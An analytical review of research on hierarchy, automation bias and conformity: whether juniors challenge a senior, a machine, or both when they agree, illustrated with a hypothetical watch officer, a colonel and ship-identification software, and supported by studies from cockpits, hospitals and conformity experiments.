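It is less clear whether hinting fails. In another of Fischer's studies, 63 pilots rated the effectiveness of different wordings, with the captains imagining that a first officer was speaking. They gave hints high marks and commands lower ones. A captain who reads a hint on paper has nothing else to attend to and knows that it concerns a problem, whereas a captain who is busy with a checklist may miss it. This difference may explain why the ratings seem to contradict the accident transcripts. A hint also reduces the downside of speaking, *C* in the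 inequality, so it can be a sensible choice for a junior who would otherwise stay silent, though it also lowers the chance of being heeded, *h*.

### What changes when the captain has chosen

Fabre and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchy in the cockpit*, tested how a superior's decision alters a junior's. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, also titled *Hierarchy in the Cockpit*, the participants were 17 male student pilots close to qualifying. They decided whether to land or go around in 50 scenarios that ranged from safe to extremely risky, first alone and then as first officer to a real Airbus A380 captain who was working with the researchers.

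Fabre describes how the experiment was staged in an article for The Conversation. The captain arrived in uniform, shook the student's hand, told an invented story about landing successfully in hazardous conditions, and left the room. For each scenario, the student made a preliminary decision that the captain would not see, learned what the captain had chosen, and then made a final decision that the captain would see. The captain chose to land in every scenario except the extremely risky ones.

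Alone, the students landed in 57 per cent of moderately risky scenarios, 34 per cent of highly risky ones and 30 per cent of extremely risky ones. With the captain, landings rose by 19 per cent in the moderately risky scenarios and by 15 per cent in the highly risky ones. Fabre does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases, so the landing rate in highly risky scenarios could have risen to either 49 or about 39 per cent.

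In moderately risky scenarios, the students were already more willing to land before they knew the captain's choice, which the researchers attribute to a wish to look competent in front of him. In highly risky scenarios, they became more willing only after they learned that he would land. This second result is more secure because the preliminary and final decisions came from the same round. Every student worked alone first, so practice or tiredness could have affected any comparison with the solo round.

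The captain could also make the students more cautious. When he decided to go around in extremely risky scenarios, they chose to land 8 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent when they were alone. The students took longer to oppose him than to agree with him.

In the high-risk scenarios, students who saw the captain as having more authority moved further towards his choice. How far they moved was not significantly correlated with how trustworthy they rated him (the correlation was 0.109, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Fabre suggests that the students may have been afraid to oppose him, and Psych Safety concludes that trust explained nothing.

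That conclusion is too strong for 17 people. A correlation of 0.109 in a group that small is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6, so trust could matter a lot. The meaning of "authority" is also uncertain. The article in The Conversation describes a captain whom students perceived as "authoritative", which could mean that he seemed expert and therefore worth believing. Psych Safety's summary has "authoritarian", which suggests that they had reason to fear him. Psych Safety also notes that the experiment made the gap in status as wide as possible, so its effects are probably larger than those in an ordinary crew.

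### Believing the senior and avoiding the cost

When the students made their final decision, unlike their preliminary one, they knew what the captain would do and he was going to see their answer. Either difference could have changed their decision. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking for a second private decision after the captain's choice. Students who switched to landing even in private would have been persuaded by the captain, while those who still privately preferred to go around but told him "land" would be avoiding the consequences of objecting.

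The difference matters because each kind of deference needs a different remedy. A junior who trusts the senior's judgment has no warning to give, even if the senior has promised to welcome objections. The captain at Lubbock had made that promise, but his first officer needed to know that the captain had not been watching the airspeed. A junior who stays silent to avoid the consequences of objecting still sees the danger, and may speak if the senior asks for objections or a rule requires them.

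By analogy, the watch officer could stay silent about the trawler for either reason. An officer who assumes the colonel has studied the images may drop the doubt, and would need to find out whether the colonel really did study them. An officer who still thinks the vessel is a trawler but is afraid to contradict the colonel would need a safe way to say so.

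## Do people challenge a machine less readily than a person?

When researchers presented the same advice or instruction as coming from a human or from a machine, the human had at least as much influence. People in experiments often follow wrong machine recommendations, even with the correct information in front of them, but this does not show that they would have challenged a person sooner. They might question a machine more freely than a superior, because some of the reasons for a junior's silence hardly apply to software. For example, a program usually cannot reprimand a first officer or damage a career, as a captain can.

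### An aid that was sometimes wrong

The best-known experiments on automation bias date from the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes one in which 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep an on-screen symbol on a moving target. This took most of their attention, but they also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the map and gauges were always right.

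The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (about 41 per cent, though the report elsewhere gives 35 per cent), while those without it missed only 0.18. Both groups faced the same six events, so the aid itself must have made people less watchful and led to these omission errors. On six other events, the aid recommended a response that the map or gauges contradicted. Participants made a commission error by following the recommendation 3.92 times on average, and nearly a quarter did so all six times.

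The aid still helped overall. Participants who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, who missed more of the routine events. Its users underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 81 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94. They probably followed it because checking would have taken their eyes off the joystick task. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds.

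### Why a second person did not help

Skitka's group ran a similar task with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs to test whether a second crew member also guards against a machine's mistakes. In each pair, the "pilot" worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" also watched for events while doing multiplication problems that stood in for navigation and radio work.

Participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each, and having a partner made no significant difference to either. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick conclude that teams and solo performers were equally likely to make both kinds of error, which is a little too strong. Scores varied widely, so an experiment of this size could easily have missed an improvement of half an error per crew, but it would almost certainly have detected a halving of commission errors.

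A second person gives the most protection when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose that each of them, working alone, would miss 40 per cent of the events that the aid fails to announce, which is close to the rate in the first experiment. The chance that both miss an event is

*p² + r × p × (1 − p)*

where *p* is each person's chance of missing it and *r* is the correlation between their misses. If they watch independently, *r* is 0 and the pair misses 16 per cent. If both wait for the aid to announce something, they miss the same events, *r* is 1 and the pair misses 40 per cent, the same as one person. At an *r* of 0.5 it misses 28 per cent. Both students were looking at the same display, so the aid's silence gave them the same reason to do nothing.

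Other explanations are possible. Skitka discusses social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. She cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. The multiplication problems will also have distracted the co-pilots. Skitka does not report how much either factor mattered, or whether any co-pilot noticed an error and did not mention it. The pilot and co-pilot were students who drew their roles at random, so the authority gradient between them was probably slight.

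The experiment also compared three kinds of instruction. Participants who were told they *could* check the aid's recommendations made an average of 3.84 commission errors, and those who were told they *must* check made 3.31. A third group, who were told to check and also taught about automation bias and the two errors it causes, made 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation had no significant effect.

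None of the instructions reduced omission errors. One likely reason is that a recommendation on the screen prompts people to remember their training and check, but nothing prompts them when the aid misses something. They can then catch the problem only if they keep scanning the gauges while doing their other tasks.

Professional pilots also sometimes fail to challenge automation. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, though they may simply have been more careful to begin with. When explaining their decisions afterwards, pilots were also likely to report remembering expected cues that had not been there. So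 if a watch officer asked the colonel whether the images really showed a missile boat, the colonel might sincerely but mistakenly say yes.

These experiments show that people check a machine too little. None of them replaced the aid with a human colleague, so they cannot show whether people would have checked a person more.

### The same advice under two labels

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) made this comparison with doctors in *Do as AI say*. They showed 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight cases each, with chest X-rays and a suggested diagnosis. The advice was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts had written all of it, but half the doctors believed it came from an AI system and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

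The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnostic accuracy. The other physicians rated the two sources about equally. The label did not significantly affect their accuracy either, though the result was close enough to the usual threshold (p = 0.08) that a small effect is possible. Accuracy depended much more on whether the advice was right. Both groups did far worse when it was wrong, whichever source it was attributed to.

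About 28 per cent of the radiologists and 42 per cent of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice. Not all of those errors came from following the advice, because some of the X-rays were difficult, and no group worked without advice to show how many errors doctors would have made anyway. The doctors were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, so some may have had doubts they did not act on. The "experienced radiologist" was a name on a web page with no power over the doctors. The experiment therefore compared a machine with a human expert, but a colonel is also a watch officer's superior.

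Four online experiments with 1,701 participants came closer to the colonel's case by presenting both the human and the machine as the participant's boss. In three of them, participants played a human resources officer who had to recommend a pay cut of up to $5,000 for an employee who was a single parent. In the basic version, the supervisor was either a senior specialist or a computer program, and in both cases controlled the participant's appraisals and promotions. After the participant proposed a figure, the supervisor told them to cut $4,151, on the grounds that single parents miss more days of work.

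The researchers measured how far each participant moved from their own figure towards the supervisor's:

*adherence = (final figure − first figure) ÷ (instructed figure − first figure)*

A score of 0 means the participant did not change the proposal, and 1 means full compliance. In the first experiment, the average was 0.31 for the human supervisor and 0.24 for the program. At these averages, a participant who first proposed $1,000 would end at about $1,980 under the human and $1,760 under the program. In the fourth experiment, which used a bonus that participants believed would go to a real person, the averages were 0.40 for the human and 0.29 for the program.

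People resisted the machine slightly more than the human, although both nominally had the same power over them. Participants may not have believed that a program would hold back a promotion. They may also have assumed that a human supervisor knew something about the employee that a program could not. When the researchers described the human supervisor as poor at empathy and planning, that supervisor had no more influence than the program (0.26 against 0.27), which favours an explanation based on judgement. But describing the program as powerful and able to feel emotions did not make people follow it more.

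All four experiments used instructions that most people would consider unfair. People may object more to a machine making moral decisions than to one identifying ships, so the resistance might disappear if the machine were judging whether a vessel is a trawler.

Gaube and colleagues and the researchers who ran the supervisor experiments measured reactions to the idea of an AI, not to a working system. Those reactions may have changed as people have become used to capable AI systems. Neither comparison appears to have been directly replicated with a current system. The closest recent evidence is a survey experiment, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, in which participants rated advice from a licensed nurse as modestly more credible than the same kind of advice from an AI. Whether the advice matched their intuition mattered more than its source. This agrees with how the radiologists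 rated advice, although their ratings did not predict what they did.

### Doctors who met contrary evidence

In the experiments so far, people had seconds or minutes to notice that a recommendation was wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) presented physicians with 60 fictitious patients in a row, all with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

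The classification was meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, so its true effectiveness was 50 points. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70 per cent recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

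| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

By following the label, physicians hid some of the evidence against it. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 "less sensitive" ones. At those rates, about 19 of the first group and 14 of the second would recover, so the label would look right only because the physicians had treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients. To find the mistake, they had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but they had left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated. Their rating of 69.5 for that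 group almost equals the recovery rate among treated patients, which suggests that many forgot to subtract the patients who would have recovered anyway.

A headquarters could make a similar mistake. If its staff investigate only the vessels that software labels hostile, they will never learn how many hostile vessels it missed.

It is less clear that the physicians deferred to the AI because it was an AI. In an earlier study by the same group, members of the public made the same mistake with a classification that the researchers had not presented as AI-based, so any official-looking label might have the same effect. In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable, or who liked AI more in general, did not follow the label significantly more than the others. Nobody had told the physicians that the system was untested, so they also had no reason at the outset to suspect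 an error. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to hospitals because, in practice, doctors know much more about a patient than a label and an outcome.

Language models can mislead doctors too, even those trained in AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did. In one arm, the researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions, and physicians in that arm scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, so the model is now old. The result still bears on current systems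 because the harm came from errors planted in plausible advice, and a better model's errors, though rarer, sound just as plausible. A later trial with ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that showing accuracy ratings beside the advice improved scores.

### When it is right to accept the advice

These trials used planted errors to test whether people would follow them. In ordinary use, a good system is right most of the time, so accepting its advice is usually sensible. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), thirteen doctors at a hospital in Seoul diagnosed 100 images of the eardrum by themselves, then diagnosed the same images three months later with an AI's answers in view. The AI got the main diagnosis right in 95 per cent of the images, more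 often than any of the three groups of doctors.

In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Yi and colleagues counted the advice as accepted if the doctor's second diagnosis matched the AI's.

| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Correct with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
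| Accepted differing advice | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Correct after accepting | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Correct after rejecting | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |

The residents accepted advice that contradicted them about four times in five. This is not necessarily too trusting, because a junior resident who is right 54 per cent of the time has good reason to defer to a system that is right 95 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, the AI would be right and the resident wrong in 43 per cent of readings (0.95 × 0.456), and the reverse would be true in fewer than 3 per cent (0.05 × 0.544). When exactly one of them is right, the odds therefore favour the AI by about 16 to 1. For a professor the odds are about 5 to 1, so professors have better grounds for relying on their own judgement.

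The high acceptance rate in this study therefore does not show automation bias. Of the 104 rejections of the advice, 71 ended in a wrong diagnosis, compared with 16 of the 395 acceptances.

To detect bias, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the machine was wrong. Yi and colleagues' counts allow a rough estimate. The doctor's first diagnosis was correct and the AI's was wrong in 41 to 46 readings, and in 13 of those, about three in ten, the doctor's second diagnosis was wrong. Some of these doctors would have changed their minds without the AI, as doctors did in 33 readings where they abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI shared. Even so, a system can improve overall accuracy while leading some doctors to abandon correct diagnoses.

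The differences between the groups rest on very few people, especially the three professors. Every doctor worked without the AI first, so learning could also explain part of the improvement. The study used images on which two specialists had agreed, which probably excluded the hardest cases. It compared doctors of different seniority receiving the AI's advice, but nobody senior had endorsed that advice, so the residents' acceptance of it can't show whether they would defer to a professor.

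The same reasoning applies to the watch officer. If the software identifies vessels correctly 95 per cent of the time, the officer should usually accept its labels. The hour of slow movement back and forth is valuable because it is evidence about this particular vessel that the software may not have used. The officer would need to know whether the software used that evidence, as well as how often its labels are right.

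### Presumed accuracy and power

From these experiments, a machine seems to influence people mainly because they presume it is accurate, while a superior also has power over them. One way to test this is to compare people's public and private answers, which should differ only if people are agreeing to avoid trouble.

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind at a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank. They gave 165 people a series of moral dilemmas. One group joined a video call with six actors who posed as participants and all gave the same unusual answers. Two other groups heard what they believed to be an AI give either an answer alone or an answer with a sentence or two of reasons. A control group answered without outside influence. Participants in the other three groups answered aloud and then wrote their answers on their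 own forms.

Spoken answers differed from written ones 56 per cent of the time in the group facing the actors, 2.6 per cent with the AI that gave reasons and 0.8 per cent with the AI that did not. People who went along with the actors often seem not to have believed what they said, whereas people had little reason to pretend to agree with a machine. One participant said, "Besides, what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

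A small gap between spoken and written answers means little if the machine persuaded hardly anyone. According to Venerina and colleagues, the AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the actors did, while the AI that gave none influenced them much less. But the preprint describes its measure of conformity inconsistently. It counts answers close to the control group's as conformity, although the actors and the AI were supposed to contradict those answers. The claim of roughly equal influence is therefore doubtful. Interviews do suggest that the AI's reasons persuaded some participants.

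The six actors were also the participant's equals, whereas a superior is one person with more power. Disapproval from a group of strangers is unpleasant, but it is not the same as a bad appraisal. The experiment shows that human pressure can make people agree with something they don't believe, and that a machine's advice may not have this effect. Neither this experiment nor Fabre's, which used a real captain, shows how much of a captain's or a colonel's influence produces agreement without belief.

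Presumed accuracy does not fully explain why people follow machines, either. It fits the ear study and the interviews, but Skitka's students followed an aid that they thought was wrong nearly one time in five, even with perfectly accurate gauges beside it. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability did not predict which of them followed its label. People seem to rely on a machine partly because it saves them the effort of checking, even when they doubt that it is always right. An officer can therefore fail to challenge the software even if he does not trust it completely and is not afraid of anyone.

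There is good evidence that people follow wrong machine recommendations without any threat of punishment, since students, pilots and physicians have all done so. There is weaker evidence that they do so mainly because they presume the machine is accurate. Cockpit research and the gap between spoken and written answers make it plausible that a superior's power adds to this tendency, but this remains an inference in the case of a military superior and an AI system.

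## Is a recommendation harder to question when the machine and the senior agree?

A recommendation is probably harder to question when the machine and the senior agree, but no published experiment appears to have tested this directly. The case rests on research into group pressure, studies in which several advisers agree, and one hospital simulation that came close to testing it. The participants were students, online volunteers and doctors, so applying the results to a watch officer and a colonel is an inference. Much also depends on whether the colonel examined the evidence himself.

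### Why agreement should make it harder

A watch officer who doubts a recommendation can side with either the software or the colonel if the two disagree. When they agree, the software's agreement gives the officer a reason to think the doubt is mistaken, and the colonel's rank makes it risky to raise a mistaken doubt.

These pressures may work on different people. In *Understanding determinants of infection control practices in surgery*, surgeons said trainees stayed silent partly because they assumed the consultant knew more. Other operating theatre staff were more afraid of offending the surgeon or provoking a bad reaction. A recommendation from software alone would probably silence mainly people who defer to greater knowledge, but one that a surgeon has endorsed could also silence those who fear the surgeon's reaction.

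A junior who disagrees is also alone. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which one student sat in a group of seven to nine young men who compared the lengths of lines. The others were working with Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People judging such lines by themselves made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time, but the 123 students who faced the group accepted its wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

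Asch then varied the number of opponents. Students made errors 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three, and larger groups added little. If software counted as a person, its agreement with the colonel would give the watch officer two opponents instead of one, a change that nearly quadrupled errors among Asch's students. This is only an analogy, because Asch's opponents were fellow students, and a colonel has far more influence than a fellow student.

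Students made only a quarter as many errors when one other person gave the right answer as when everyone else agreed on a wrong one. Even a dissenter who was more wrong than the majority reduced errors to 9 per cent. But if a partner who had been answering correctly joined the majority after six rounds, students gave in about as often as those who had never had a partner. A watch officer who heard the colonel criticise the software and then saw him approve its label would be in a similar position.

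Stanley Milgram found a similar effect with authorities instead of equals. In his obedience experiments, a scientist ordered participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. His book *Obedience to Authority* (1974) describes a variation in which two scientists gave the orders and then began to contradict each other. Nearly all of the 20 participants stopped almost immediately. They could stop without defying everyone in charge because one of the scientists was telling them to. If the colonel and the software agree, a watch officer who doubts the recommendation has neither of them to side with.

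It is less certain that people count a machine towards unanimity. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) summarises earlier research in which Brandstetter and colleagues repeated Asch's experiment with robots and found no significant conformity, while Salomons and colleagues did find it with a different procedure. The difficulty of the task may explain the difference. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reviews studies in which people conformed less to robots than to humans on simple visual tasks, but robots had more influence when the answer was uncertain, as in judging emotions. A grey shape in a satellite image is harder to identify than the longer of two lines, so the software's agreement probably has some influence there.

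AI advice may also weaken a junior's doubt before they voice it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to admit not knowing an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. Juniors often begin an objection by admitting uncertainty, as in "I'm not sure that's a warship." If AI advice makes such admissions rarer, some juniors will never start to object, whatever the colonel does.

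### Why the machine might make it easier

A recommendation could also be easier to question when the machine and the senior agree, because some people distrust algorithms. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe "algorithm aversion", in which people discount a program's advice after seeing it make a few errors. A watch officer who saw the software mislabel two trawlers last week may give the colonel's approval less weight because it relies on the software.

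Relying on AI can also look bad. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants classified images over 50 rounds with AI recommendations. Those with reason to care how others saw them used the AI about 10 per cent less, although the researchers paid them only for accuracy, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points. If staff think less of people who lean on AI, they may be less impressed by a colonel who went with the software than by one who made the identification alone.

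Both effects depend on the setting. Yasseri and colleagues also describe "algorithm appreciation", a preference for algorithms that appears particularly in analysis and prediction. Identifying ships is closer to those tasks than to moral judgement. They add that an organisation's rules can give a program's output authority. When a headquarters buys the software, trains people on it and builds it into the approval process, it signals to staff that they should take the label seriously.

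A different argument is that software gives a junior something to criticise other than the colonel. The watch officer can ask whether the program accounted for the vessel's slow movement, which is politer than asking whether the colonel did. Juniors do look for indirect ways to raise concerns. In *Facing hierarchy*, eight trainee obstetricians faced a supervisor who made a scripted error that endangered a mother and her baby. Their strategies included simply reporting the clinical facts and presenting the facts in a way that might sway the supervisor.

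No study described here shows that juniors use software in this way, or that seniors take it better. Doing so also looks harder after the colonel has approved the label, because any mistake by the software is then one the colonel failed to catch. A question about the software is also still mitigated speech, which is easy to dismiss.

Distrust and politeness could therefore make a challenge easier in some headquarters, especially where the software has a poor reputation and the senior has not yet committed to its answer. They would not help the officer much where staff generally trust the software and the colonel has already approved the label.

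### What the colonel's approval is worth

Whether juniors should defer to a machine's recommendation that a senior has endorsed depends on how much evidence the endorsement adds.

Suppose that a missile boat and a trawler are equally likely at first. The software labels 90 per cent of missile boats as hostile, but also 20 per cent of trawlers. A hostile label is therefore 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5 times as likely if the vessel is a missile boat, and it raises the odds from 1 to 1 to 4.5 to 1. This multiplier is called a likelihood ratio. Suppose also that the colonel, judging the images without the software, would call 80 per cent of missile boats hostile and 20 per cent of trawlers, a ratio of 4. If the two make their mistakes independently, their ratios multiply:

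*4.5 × 4 = 18*

The odds are now 18 to 1 that the vessel is a missile boat, a probability of 95 per cent.

Now suppose that the colonel accepts the label without looking 80 per cent of the time and judges independently only in the remaining 20 per cent. Given a hostile label, the chance that he approves it is

*0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96* for a missile boat

*0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84* for a trawler

The senior approves 96 per cent of correct labels and 84 per cent of wrong ones, so his approval has a likelihood ratio of only 0.96 ÷ 0.84 = 1.14. It raises the probability that the label is right from 82 per cent, for the software alone, to 84 per cent, or odds of 5.1 to 1.

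The watch officer has seen the vessel move slowly back and forth for an hour. If trawlers are ten times as likely as missile boats to move like that, the observation cuts the odds that the vessel is a missile boat rather than a trawler to a tenth of what they were.

| | Colonel judges independently | Colonel copies 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of the software's label | 4.5 | 4.5 |
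| Likelihood ratio of the colonel's approval | 4 | 1.14 |
| Odds of a missile boat | 18 to 1 (95%) | 5.1 to 1 (84%) |
| Odds after the officer's observation | 1.8 to 1 (64%) | 0.51 to 1 (34%) |

In the first case the vessel is still more likely to be a missile boat, while in the second it is more likely to be a trawler. In both cases the screen shows a hostile label and the colonel's approval. With these numbers, a trawler becomes the more likely answer once the colonel copies the machine's label more than about 23 per cent of the time.

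For the headquarters, the officer should speak up in either case, because a one-in-three chance of attacking a fishing boat is far too high to ignore. But the officer also bears a personal cost, and under the earlier inequality, *q × h × B > C*, speaks only if the expected benefit exceeds it. The invented values are the same: 100 for the harm prevented, 5 for the cost of speaking and 0.1 for the chance that the senior will act, since the colonel would have to reverse his own decision. An officer who thinks the approval was independent puts *q*, here the chance of a trawler, at 0.36, so the expected benefit is 3.6 and the officer stays silent. An officer who knows that the approval was probably copied puts *q* at 0.66, so the expected benefit is 6.6 and the officer speaks. Mistaking a copied approval for an independent one can therefore silence a junior whose reasoning is otherwise sound.

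A colonel's *refusal* to approve is equally strong evidence whether he usually copies the software or always judges independently, because he can reject a label only when he looks for himself. In this example, his rejection would favour a trawler by 4 to 1 in both columns. His rejection rate also indicates how often he copies. An independent colonel would reject about 31 per cent of the software's hostile labels, while one who copied 80 per cent of the time would reject about 6 per cent. A junior who has never seen the colonel overrule the software therefore has good reason to give his approvals little weight.

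The numbers are invented, and real sources are rarely fully independent even when nobody copies, since the same blurred image may mislead both the colonel and the software. The officer could also make the opposite mistake of giving the hour of slow movement too much weight. If the colonel knew about it and approved the label anyway, he has already taken it into account, and the officer should not count it again at full weight. The officer therefore needs to know what evidence the colonel looked at as well as what he decided.

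### People treat agreement as proof

Experiments suggest that people do not make this adjustment on their own. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had bought or assessed used cars to judge whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. Everyone saw the photographs, the specifications and an AI's overall verdict. Half also saw two partial verdicts from the AI, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications.

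The researchers selected the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75 per cent of the time, whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore gave no indication of whether the overall verdict was right, but people responded as if it did. Seeing the partial verdicts agree raised their acceptance of correct advice from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent and lowered their rejection of wrong advice from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. Seeing the partial verdicts disagree made almost no difference.

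This result needs some caution. Mishra and colleagues predicted that the extra verdicts would help most when they disagreed, but that prediction failed. They found the effect of agreement in exploratory analyses, and the figures for wrong advice come from only eight listings. Participants also received no feedback that could have shown them that agreement meant nothing.

All the verdicts came from a single model, GPT-5.1, so they could share the same mistakes, much as a colonel who copies the software's recommendation repeats any mistake in it. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research in which people treated dependent sources as independent confirmation even after learning that they should count only independent support. So warning juniors that some endorsements are copied may not be enough to make them discount those endorsements.

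Tsuchiya and Baba studied panels of separate AI advisers. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered before and after reading the advice. Each adviser was right 70 per cent of the time. The table compares panels of three that were unanimous with panels that split two to one.

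| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the panel's answer: unanimous panel | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Switched to the majority's answer: split panel | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Kept a correct answer against wrong advice: unanimous panel | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept a correct answer against wrong advice: split panel | 60% | 75% | 65% |

In this experiment, unanimous panels were more accurate, so people had good reason to give them more weight. But people also usually abandoned a correct answer when a unanimous panel was wrong. In the reoffending and dating tasks, a single dissenter among five advisers made people less likely to switch, similar to Asch's result. Adding advisers did not by itself consistently increase reliance.

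Participants also reported little pressure, with average ratings from 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, so most of them probably switched because they believed the panel. A colonel would add the social pressure that the panels lacked.

A second opinion can also make people rely less on an AI. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) had people use an AI's advice to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. When the researchers always showed a second opinion beside the AI's, people followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice. The effect was strongest when the second opinion often disagreed with the AI. It made little difference whether the researchers attributed that opinion to another person or to another AI.

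The two sets of results are compatible if people respond to visible agreement and disagreement without considering how informative they are. Whether the advice was right or wrong, Mishra's participants followed more of it when they saw agreement, and Lu's followed less of it when they saw a good deal of disagreement. This suggests that a colonel who regularly overrules the software would make juniors more willing to question it, sometimes without good reason, while one who approves everything would make them less willing.

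None of these advisers had authority over the participants. A study described in Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (2026) came a little closer by pairing an AI with a professional. Participants received a recommendation from a doctor, "Dr. Alex", and an AI chatbot then agreed or disagreed with it. Agreement raised their confidence in the recommendation, while disagreement made the medical facts seem less certain and the doctor seem lazier. Dr. Alex was also an AI simulation, and both effects appeared only among participants who saw it as human-like. The study supports the idea that an AI's agreement makes an expert's recommendation more convincing, but patients aren't subordinates, and feeling less confident in a recommendation is different from objecting to it.

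### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the watch officer's situation. The researchers brought 38 intensive care physicians into a simulated ward in London, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for a total of 228 trials. The physician examined the patient, chose doses of two treatments and then saw a recommendation attributed to an AI system. The researchers had written the recommendations, and in 76 trials they made them unsafe by setting at least one dose far too high or too low.

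Physicians then said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. They either stopped or asked for a senior opinion on 92 per cent of the unsafe ones.

These doctors resisted the machine much better than the students and physicians in most of the earlier experiments, and the set-up helped them. They had already chosen their own doses, had no time pressure and knew that nobody had tested the system on new patients. The errors were also extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the stopping rate. A watch officer who sees the label first, on a busy night, has none of these advantages.

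Juniors, those with less than five years in intensive care, relied heavily on being able to ask for help:

| | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a second opinion | 70% | 28% |
| Stopped unsafe advice | 79% | 83% |
| Stopped or escalated unsafe advice | 94% | 91% |

The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant, but the difference in requests for help was large and clear. The figures for stopping do not quite average out to the overall 83 per cent. Physicians also asked for help more often after seeing unsafe advice (57 per cent of trials) than after safe advice (36 per cent). The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be the ones who asked, so asking protected those who most needed help.

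That protection could be especially important for juniors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that medical students deferred to wrong AI advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did.

In half of the unsafe trials, the nurse then had three scripted attempts to persuade the physician to allow the unsafe dose. Two of the 38 physicians, both juniors, gave in. This is the only part of the experiment in which a person backed the machine, and it allows a before-and-after comparison because the physicians first judged the AI's advice alone, then the same advice with the nurse's support. The change was small, but two cases in 38 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 18 per cent.

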